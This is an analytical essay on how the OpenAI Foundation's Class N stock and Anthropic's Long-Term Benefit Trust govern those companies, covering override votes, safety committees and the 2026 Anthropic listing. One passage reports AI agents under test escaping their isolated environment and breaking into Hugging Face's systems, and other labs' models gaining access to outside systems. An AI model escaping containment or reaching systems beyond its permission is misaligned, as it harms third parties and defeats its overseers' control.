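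Fried and Stein-Perlman both expect trustees to hold back because stockholders could overrule them. Fried worries more about trustees who make an expensive mistake, while Stein-Perlman worries about investors who put profit ahead of safety. If those are the only dangers, a high threshold is a sensible compromise, because stockholders can overrule the trust if they broadly agree, but a few impatient funds cannot.

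While Anthropic was private, the voting requirements for an override protected the trust much better against investors alone than against investors and founders together. Suppose the trustees concluded that Anthropic's leaders were taking reckless risks, and their directors voted to replace the chief executive. The founders would have a personal reason to oppose the trust, and many investors might join them to protect the company's value. The override required votes from these two groups. If the founders instead sided with the trustees against investors who wanted a faster release, they could block the override route that used separate votes, and also the single-vote route if they held more than 15% of the general votes.

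## The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock since October 2025

In November 2023 a nonprofit's board had full legal control of OpenAI and chose its own successors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which owned 49% of the nonprofit's for-profit subsidiary, pressed the board to reverse its decision, and about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fried and Reiter recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). The board reinstated Altman on 22 November. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

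### From full control to a class of stock

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its subsidiary, which would become a public benefit corporation with the nonprofit as a large shareholder. Under the existing terms, investors could earn only a set multiple of their money, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap.

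The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. After talks with both offices, the board decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, as OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that month.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the company at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

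The foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of shares, OpenAI's Class N stock. Fried and Reiter cite a clause in the company's charter that gives the foundation a majority of the votes in director elections as long as it owns one Class N share. This resembles a fixed-percentage share, but it lets the foundation choose every director, even if new investors diluted its 26% stake to 5%.

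Even so, the foundation has less control than it did until 2025, when the nonprofit's directors could run the business themselves rather than choose the people who run it and veto certain decisions.

### Who can remove a director

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the foundation "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The clause on removal gives it only "the power and authority", without "sole". Under article V of the company's charter, other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

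Commentators describe that vote differently. Fried and Reiter count only the shares that the foundation does not own. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition of advocates and a former OpenAI employee, describes a vote of the company's shareholders in which the foundation's 26% would make removal harder. With the stakes at closing and one vote per share, the two readings give very different results:

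| | Foundation's shares do not count | Foundation's shares count |
|---|---|---|
| Support needed, as a part of all shares | 49% | 67% |
| Support needed, as a part of the other holders' shares | 67% | 90% |
| Could Microsoft block a removal alone? | Yes | Only with help, such as the foundation's |

Future share issues would make it easier to remove a director only on the second reading, because they would reduce the foundation's part of the vote. On the first reading, the foundation's stake is irrelevant.

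The coalition worries that investors could remove the directors who care most about the mission. Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite", because the foundation can immediately appoint a replacement of its choice. They seem to be right as long as the foundation's own board is united. Shareholders cannot remove anyone from that board, so a foundation director removed from the company's board could still help choose the successor.

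### What needs the foundation's consent

While the foundation holds OpenAI's Class N stock, the company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's governance guidelines or its stated mission;
- agree to a merger or similar deal that the charter treats as a liquidation, or sell material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- issue or create other stock that can vote for directors;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

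The last item expressly covers changes made through a merger. Other special classes have lost their rights because their terms left this out. The fourth item has an exception for Class B stock, which the company may authorise freely and issue to pay for acquisitions. The exception implies that Class B has some vote for directors. The foundation should keep its majority in those elections even if the company issues more Class B shares, but its ordinary stake would be diluted.

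All of these rights end if the foundation gives up its Class N stock. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, the foundation's board decides when, "if ever", to do so. The agreement sets no minimum period for holding the stock, and no shareholder or official has to approve the decision. The Carlsberg Foundation's directors, by contrast, must keep a majority of the votes unless the authorities approve a change to their charter.

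The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights. That list does not mention surrendering the stock, which is the most direct way to give up those rights. Surrender would probably count as a change of control, but it is odd that the drafters did not say so.

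### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorney general gets 21 days' notice, which allows time to sue, but cannot veto the proposal. The office can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the foundation for them. It can also take disputes about the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the office's written consent. The attorney general's decision not to oppose the recapitalisation depended on OpenAI having supplied complete and accurate information, and the office kept all its other legal rights.

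Delaware News (2025) lists similar commitments to Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Both offices can also use their general authority over charities. The foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public, so an attorney general could in principle sue if they appointed, or failed to remove, company directors who undermined the mission. The public cannot bring such a suit, and neither attorney general has a vote on the company's board.

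Not For Private Gain says the new arrangement may produce more supervision in practice, even though the foundation has less control. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its mission each year. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general will have the will, resources or political influence to do much. The Hershey case shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from giving up control, but that attorney general was running for governor and had the support of angry voters.

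### The power to halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a dangerous product without changing the board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Changing the board would take longer because the foundation would have to find new directors. Those directors would also owe duties to the company and make their own decisions.

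The committee's power is also narrower. It covers only safety and security, and it is a power to delay or refuse. For example, the committee could not make the company support an AI safety law or stop it from lobbying against one.

The foundation's power over board seats is in the charter, while the committee's right to approve the company's actions comes from a contract between the foundation and the company. OpenAI must give California's attorney general that contract and any material amendments, but has not published it. It also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know the limits of "safety and security". Fried and Reiter suspect that the category is broad, because so many AI projects raise safety or security issues.

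Under an unusual charter rule that supports the committee, the company's own directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues. The charter also frees directors from liability for following the rule, so a shareholder who lost money on a delayed model would have great difficulty suing them.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted (Not For Private Gain (2026)). This is better evidence than Anthropic's trust had produced by then, though nobody has disclosed which models were delayed or for how long. A short delay before a launch costs a company much less than abandoning a profitable model.

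### Nearly the same people on both boards

The main objection to the structure concerns who exercises these rights. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. By September only Kolter sat on one and not the other:

| Board | Directors in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Foundation and company | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince |
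| Foundation only | Zico Kolter, who may observe the company's board meetings |

OpenAI's Class N stock would prevent an outside bidder from electing any directors, even one who bought every share that the foundation does not own. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid from Musk.

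The stock offers much less protection against the board's own commercial interests. If the company's directors put revenue ahead of the mission, the foundation can replace them, but nine of the foundation's ten directors also sit on the company's board and would be judging themselves. They are expected to follow different duties depending on the meeting, and must take annual training on the subject. The agreement that set these conditions also shows how close the two bodies are, since a lawyer for OpenAI's operating company signed it for the nonprofit.

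Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial stake in the company whose directors it appoints. That stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the foundation's warrant rewards very fast growth. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed when the public would benefit from caution.

OpenAI says the shared boards avoid "fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. It also argues that ordinary equity helps it raise capital and attract staff, and that the foundation, as a large shareholder, will have more to spend on its mission as the company grows. Some overlap makes practical sense, because directors who know little about a company are badly placed to supervise it. The directors who dismissed Altman had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened.

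But directors can be well informed without serving on both boards. Kolter, for example, has the right to attend company meetings and receive the board's papers. Research on Danish foundations found that companies tended to do better when their foundations were more separate from them. California's agreement requires at least one more existing foundation director to serve only on the foundation's board within a year of the recapitalisation. The deadline is in late October 2026, and OpenAI had not named that person by early September. A second separate director would help the safety committee more than the full board, where two people out of ten can easily lose a vote.

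A change to the company's bylaws may also protect Altman from dismissal. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer found that dismissing the chief executive has required two thirds of the company's non-employee directors since October 2025. With eight such directors, that means six votes instead of five. The rule would not have saved Altman in 2023, when all three outside directors backed his dismissal. The foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors, if its own board chose to.

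### The coalition's assessment after ten months

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the foundation's continued hold on Class N, and presumed compliance on eight others. It found potential breaches of three:

- the rule that the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security;
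- the duty to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs;
- the requirement for a majority of independent directors.

Most of the remaining commitments were not yet due or were impossible to check from public information.

The first concern comes mainly from an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. AI agents under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems, but the coalition considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

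It is unclear whether anyone told the safety committee about the warnings before the attack. Stopping a release would not have helped, because the company was still testing the models internally. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, but it would have needed to know about the problem in time. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

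The coalition is not neutral, since it opposed the restructuring from the start. The incident shows that OpenAI made bad safety decisions, but not that its directors made them for profit, which the charter forbids. The coalition's case that the board lacks independence is also arguable. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but the coalition objects that most of the others have business ties to it. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The complaint about staff is the most convincing, because a committee cannot use its veto well if it depends on the company to tell it about decisions it may need to block.

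### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter worry that the foundation may one day do too much, rather than too little, as the coalition fears. They compare the foundation with Ben & Jerry's independent board. In both companies, investors supplied the money but could not dismiss the people who protected the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that these people harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

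The independent directors held nine of the eleven seats on Ben & Jerry's board, and Unilever filled the other two. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the brand that it reasonably judged to be against the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

The board's refusal to renew the Israeli licence led to permanent sales there. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman, reportedly in part because of worries about safety, lost their seats as a result, and prominent safety-minded researchers later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's design, which includes a stockholder override.

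Ben & Jerry's board is less comparable to the OpenAI Foundation in its powers. It could not choose the chief executive, and Unilever got around it by transferring the Israeli business to the licensee. When Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025, the new parent, Magnum, changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the parent's two appointees. The former directors challenged the changes in court.

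These events suggest at least as strongly that the mission body had too little power as that it had too much. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) argues that it had too little, because the structure exposed the mission to a parent company that nobody could restrain. OpenAI's investors cannot bypass the foundation in the same way, because selling material assets or weakening Class N requires the foundation's consent.

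The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. The company lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the July 2021 announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same period. The sales by American states' pension funds show that the dispute had a cost, but much of the fall may have had other causes.

An override probably wouldn't have improved either outcome for the mission. Unilever owned all of Ben & Jerry's, so it could have met any supermajority requirement alone and dismissed the independent directors the first time they disagreed with it. At OpenAI, investors would presumably have used an override to bring Altman back, which happened anyway. The investors would have worried less that week, but the safety-minded directors would still have lost.

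Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes a mission body more likely to do too little. Their preference makes sense for investors, but two failures are not much evidence that it is better for the public. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.) Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat 2023, partly because engineers could take an abandoned project to a rival. They worry instead about unpredictable successors, and Ben & Jerry's supports that concern, since open conflict there took two decades to arrive.

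### Plans for a public offering

In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. It had not amended the company's charter since the recapitalisation. Selling ordinary shares to the public would dilute the foundation's 26% stake but leave its Class N rights intact. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the safety committee's contract, will survive the listing.

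New investors might ask for more influence over the board. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The foundation would have to consent to any loss of its Class N rights, but its board is almost identical to the company board that would be trying to sell the shares, so the attorneys general would be the only independent party with the power to resist.

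## Anthropic's Class T stock after the 2026 public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors, but the company's seven co-founders gained a majority of the general vote. This may have given the founders, whom the trust is partly there to supervise, a chance to overrule the trustees, and it removed most of whatever chance outside stockholders had of doing so.

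The day before trading began, Anthropic announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, nearly all of them new (Anthropic, 2026). The banks that managed the sale bought another 147 million (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought a further $26 billion of stock privately. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that was co-written with a bot and cites the final prospectus.

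By early December the new structure had been in use for just over two weeks, and no annual meeting had taken place under it. Almost everything known about it comes from its rules.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes in the registration statement it filed in October:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
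| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | None |

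Amazon held 14.6% of all stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. The stock in the private sale was also all Anthropic's Class N, so the largest outside investors still have no general vote. Class N generally converts to Class A when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so if Amazon sold its stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes that Amazon did not have.

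Class F was new, and the company's leaders had never had extra votes before. The company wanted to protect them from outside stockholders' pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026).

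A fixed-percentage share suits these founders because each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing. Together they held roughly a tenth of the company. With super-voting shares that carry ten votes each, a holder needs more than 9.1% of the capital to keep a majority, so the founders would have lost theirs as they gave their stock away. Under Class F, a founder can give away 98% and still take part in deciding how the share votes. If all seven gave away that much, they would control 50.1% of the general vote with about 0.2% of the company.

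### Two majorities over different things

The founders' 50.1% applies to the general vote, which decides resolutions put to stockholders and elects three directors. Only the trust, through its single share, votes on the other four, so the founders could win every general vote without choosing a majority of the board.

| Decision | Who normally decides |
|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board, where the trust's directors have four of seven seats |
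| Elect the three general directors | The founders, through Class F |
| Elect or remove the trust's directors | The trust, subject to a condition on one seat |
| Approve a merger or amend the charter | The board and then the stockholders, so either majority can refuse |

Delaware law requires both approvals in the last row, so the founders and the trust can each block the other's larger plans. The trust has more power over business decisions that the board makes alone.

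The founders also gained a seat, because the general vote now elects all three directors the trust does not choose, including the one preferred stockholders used to elect.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. For example, the trustees cannot order a model delayed themselves.

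### The trustees, and a seat that needs another approval

The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when the company filed its prospectus. Neil Buddy Shah was still chair. The others were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a research institute; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, was no longer a trustee.

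Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served for less than six months when the shares began trading. Anthropic cited Bernanke's experience of the 2008 financial crisis as one of his qualifications. Someone who has run a central bank in a crisis is probably hard to intimidate, but would still need good advice on whether a particular AI model is dangerous.

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder.

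A founder can sit on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance because the trust controls a majority of the board. Nasdaq usually requires companies to keep executives off such committees, but the trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice gives the company time to argue against a candidate it dislikes, but not the power to veto one.

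Zinner reports that one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. Anthropic's registration statement is consistent with such a condition, since it describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove its directors.

The condition could matter a great deal because the trust has a majority of only one. It can fill three seats without that approval, and the founders can also fill three, so whoever can withhold approval of the seventh director can keep the trust from getting its majority, at least for a time. This power would seriously limit the trust if the founders held it, but the danger would be much smaller if it belonged to someone independent of them.

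### If the company issues much more stock

Anthropic will probably need more money. It has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Suppose there are 10 billion Class A shares and the company issues another 10 billion. Class F must always have 50.1% of the general vote, so its votes equal the Class A votes multiplied by 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004.

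| | Before the issue | After the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Class A votes | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| Class F votes | 10.04 billion | 20.08 billion |
| Founders' part of the general vote through Class F | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Part of the general vote of an investor with 1 billion Class A shares | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Seats the trust can fill | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Only the existing Class A holders lose voting power. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their majority is slightly larger than the table shows, and that small extra part shrinks. If Anthropic sold Class N stock instead, nobody's voting power would change until the buyers resold the stock.

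Class T's power does not depend on the number of votes. Enlarging the board would not easily weaken it either, because the registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the authorised board, not a fixed number, so a board of nine would need five trust directors.

The company could still try to create a new class of stock with the right to elect its own directors. That would require a charter amendment, which the trust's directors could refuse to propose. Dilution is therefore a small danger to the trust as long as it keeps its board seats filled.

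### If a large investor demands a new board

A fund that bought 30% of the Class A shares to elect directors who would release models faster would have about 15% of the general vote. Even if every other Class A holder supported the fund, together they would have 49.9%, and the founders would outvote them. Class A holders could not vote on the trust's four seats. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any stockholder vote.

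Public stockholders could influence the outcome of a vote if the founders disagree. A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC must agree on how to vote the Class F stock. If they don't, its votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. For example, if Class A splits 60 to 40, Class F splits in the same proportion, and the Class A majority wins.

A deadlock among the founders should be rare while there are seven of them, since seven yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. It could happen only if a founder abstained or left, or if the founders were choosing among several candidates. The founders' own Class A shares would also count towards the result. If a deadlock did occur, the fund and its allies might win all three general seats, but the trust would still have four directors.

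The fund could sell its shares or complain in public, and a low share price might worry employees who own stock. The fund might also sue, though public benefit corporation law gives directors broad discretion to put the mission first.

Suppliers have a different kind of influence. Google, for example, had agreed to provide up to $20 billion of further financing, subject to conditions, and its purchase of $10 billion of stock in November halved that commitment. Suppliers' contracts also determine when Anthropic can draw money and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure. But a company that needs a supplier's chips has to take that supplier's wishes seriously, as OpenAI's directors learned when Microsoft opposed them in 2023.

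For now, Anthropic seems able to resist such pressure. It had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With the money from the offering, it could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over. That independence may not last, because that year's payments are only about 8% of what it has promised to spend. In *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, The Irish Times (2026) expected the company to spend its first years asking investors for patience.

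### Who can overrule the trust now

Before the listing, debate focused on the charter's two override routes, especially the one that required 85% of the general votes. By September 2026, outsiders could no longer find an override in the charter.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing differently, writing in a list of takeaways that the founders will largely run Anthropic through Class F and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. The takeaway does not give the size of the majorities, but it implies that the founders cannot overrule the trust alone and do not need outside investors to do so.

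Class E is the obvious way for employees to take part. Popular AI describes it as voting on "specified protections", which suggests that the founders need the employees' consent to remove a safeguard. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. These roles differ because employees who must consent to a change can protect the trust by doing nothing, whereas employees who break ties have to choose a side. Under either arrangement, founders and employees could defeat the trustees if they agreed with one another.

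The trust owns all of Class T and could refuse to give up the class's rights, so such an override would need a basis in the trust agreement or the terms of the stock.

| | Terms from November 2025 | Mowshowitz's reading of the October 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Could block the route with separate votes, and the single vote if they held more than 15% | Needed |
| Employees | Voted only as ordinary stockholders | Needed, together with the founders |
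| Outside investors | Normally needed on both routes | Not needed |
| Outside investors without the founders | Could succeed if they held 85% of the general votes | Cannot win a general vote, where Class A has 49.9% |

If the 85% rule had carried over, an override would have needed the 50.1 points from the founders' Class F share and another 34.9 from Class A, or about 70% of the Class A votes. The founders could have vetoed any override, but they would still have needed broad support from other stockholders to pass one. Under the actual rule, as Mowshowitz reads it, they need the support of people who work for them.

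Public stockholders would then not normally help decide whether the trust survives. They might do so if the founders were deadlocked and Class F followed the Class A vote on that question too.

Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's structure, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, depended on investors' power to end the trust. If founders and employees now hold that power, the case is weaker, because investors must rely on them to use it at the right time.

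An override would not necessarily remove the mission from the charter. Anthropic planned for the possibility that Class T could disappear or pass to someone outside the trust, saying it wanted "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This offers some protection, but the people that purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue to enforce it, so without the trust the mission would depend much more on who chose the directors than on how their duty was worded.

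### If the trust's directors and the founders disagree over safety

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that can do much of its own research, and tests suggest it may be dangerous. The trust's directors want to wait six months, which would cost tens of billions of dollars in sales. The founders think a rival will release a similar model anyway and that waiting would achieve little.

The case is plausible. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but will take other steps to slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also told investors that it might lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research.

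The board would decide first, and the outcome might depend on one seat:

| The trust's four seats | Vote on the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All filled, and all four directors support it | 4–3 | The model waits |
| One empty, and the other three support it | 3–3 | The chief executive decides, if the rule on ties from before the listing still applies |
| All filled, but one director sides with the founders | 3–4 | The company releases the model |

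The table covers the case in which the three general directors vote together. If the old rule on ties still applies, an empty trust seat has nearly the same effect as a vote for management.

If the board voted for the delay, the founders could not use Class F to remove the trust's directors. They would have to persuade the trustees to replace those directors, or try to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The founders might not need to hold a vote, because the trustees would have good reason to compromise early if they believed that most employees supported the founders.

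The employees' attitude is hard to predict. Many presumably joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, and some would understand the test results better than the trustees did. But they also work for the founders, and those who own stock would lose money from a long delay. OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed their dismissed chief executive in 2023. Employees would probably be a good check on founders who wanted to do something obviously reckless, but a poor one if the trust's directors had just dismissed a popular founder.

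The disagreement could also be reversed, with the founders wanting to hold back a model and the trust's directors thinking the evidence too weak to justify the loss. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official. Both have wide experience, but neither is an AI researcher, and the founders know the technology much better. In such a disagreement, founders and employees would serve safety by overriding the trust.

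### A shield for the trust, or a check on it

One argument for founder control is that it shields Anthropic from stock market pressure. Investors have just put more than $100 billion into a company that may need to turn down profitable opportunities. Without Class F, a group of funds could win the three general seats, use them to press the trust's directors for faster releases, and reject charter changes that the mission required. Class F leaves outside investors little reason to start such a campaign.

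Anthropic described its founders in the filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have also reduced their financial interest in an aggressive strategy by pledging four-fifths of their stock. Each founder's remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion at the offering price, but people with that much money have little need for more.

Founder control is common and does not seem to have deterred investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This does not show that unequal votes improve a company, because founders can most easily demand extra votes when investors already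 expect the business to do well.

*Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's reaction that Anthropic was asking Wall Street to fund its ambitions but "not necessarily to call the shots". This is right about stockholder votes. It is harder to say whether the trust can resist the people who do have the votes.

Anthropic created the trust because even well-meaning executives may make bad decisions under commercial pressure. The founders feel that pressure because they run the company, and their reputations depend on its success. A fund that wanted faster growth could make its case to them as easily as to the trustees. The listing makes it much harder for the fund to outvote the founders, but doesn't prevent it from persuading them.

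The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Class F probably makes the trust safer whenever the founders and trustees agree, which may be nearly all the time. When they disagree, the founders are the trust's most dangerous opponents, and if Mowshowitz is right, they can win with the support of their staff. The trust could then delay the founders and make them explain themselves to their employees, but it could not reliably stop them.

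That still has some value, because an override would be a public act by a listed company. The founders would have to defend it to regulators, customers and the press, and might lose valuable staff. Trustees with good evidence of danger could make an override very damaging. The trustees' position would be stronger if everyone knew in advance how large a majority of employees the founders needed to override them, because a simple majority of a loyal staff is much easier to assemble than three quarters.

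*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast presented by Frazier (2026), features Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussing what could make a promise about safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Two weeks of trading provide no evidence about this. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so investors were at least willing to pay more than the offering price for stock that gave them no power to change the board.

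### When the founders leave

Class F ends once the number of founders in the LLC has been below three for 90 days. Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. While all seven remain, four must agree in order to direct 50.1% of the general vote, but if only three are left, two can direct it.

After Class F ends, the Class A holders will decide general votes. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so stockholders will elect only about a third of it each year. If the three general seats fall into different groups, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A votes would gain one seat a year. After three years, it would have three directors to the trust's four.

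Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would become the most powerful body in the company. An override that required the founders' vote would also stop working, unless the documents gave their role in it to someone else. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The trustees' backgrounds partly support that view. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, was an AI safety researcher, but the four in office at the listing had worked mainly in global health, national security, economics and physics. They could hire experts, and their successors may have different backgrounds. The trustees can rely on the founders' technical judgement while the founders remain, but once most of the founders have left, the trustees will have to find directors who can assess a dangerous model without their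 help.
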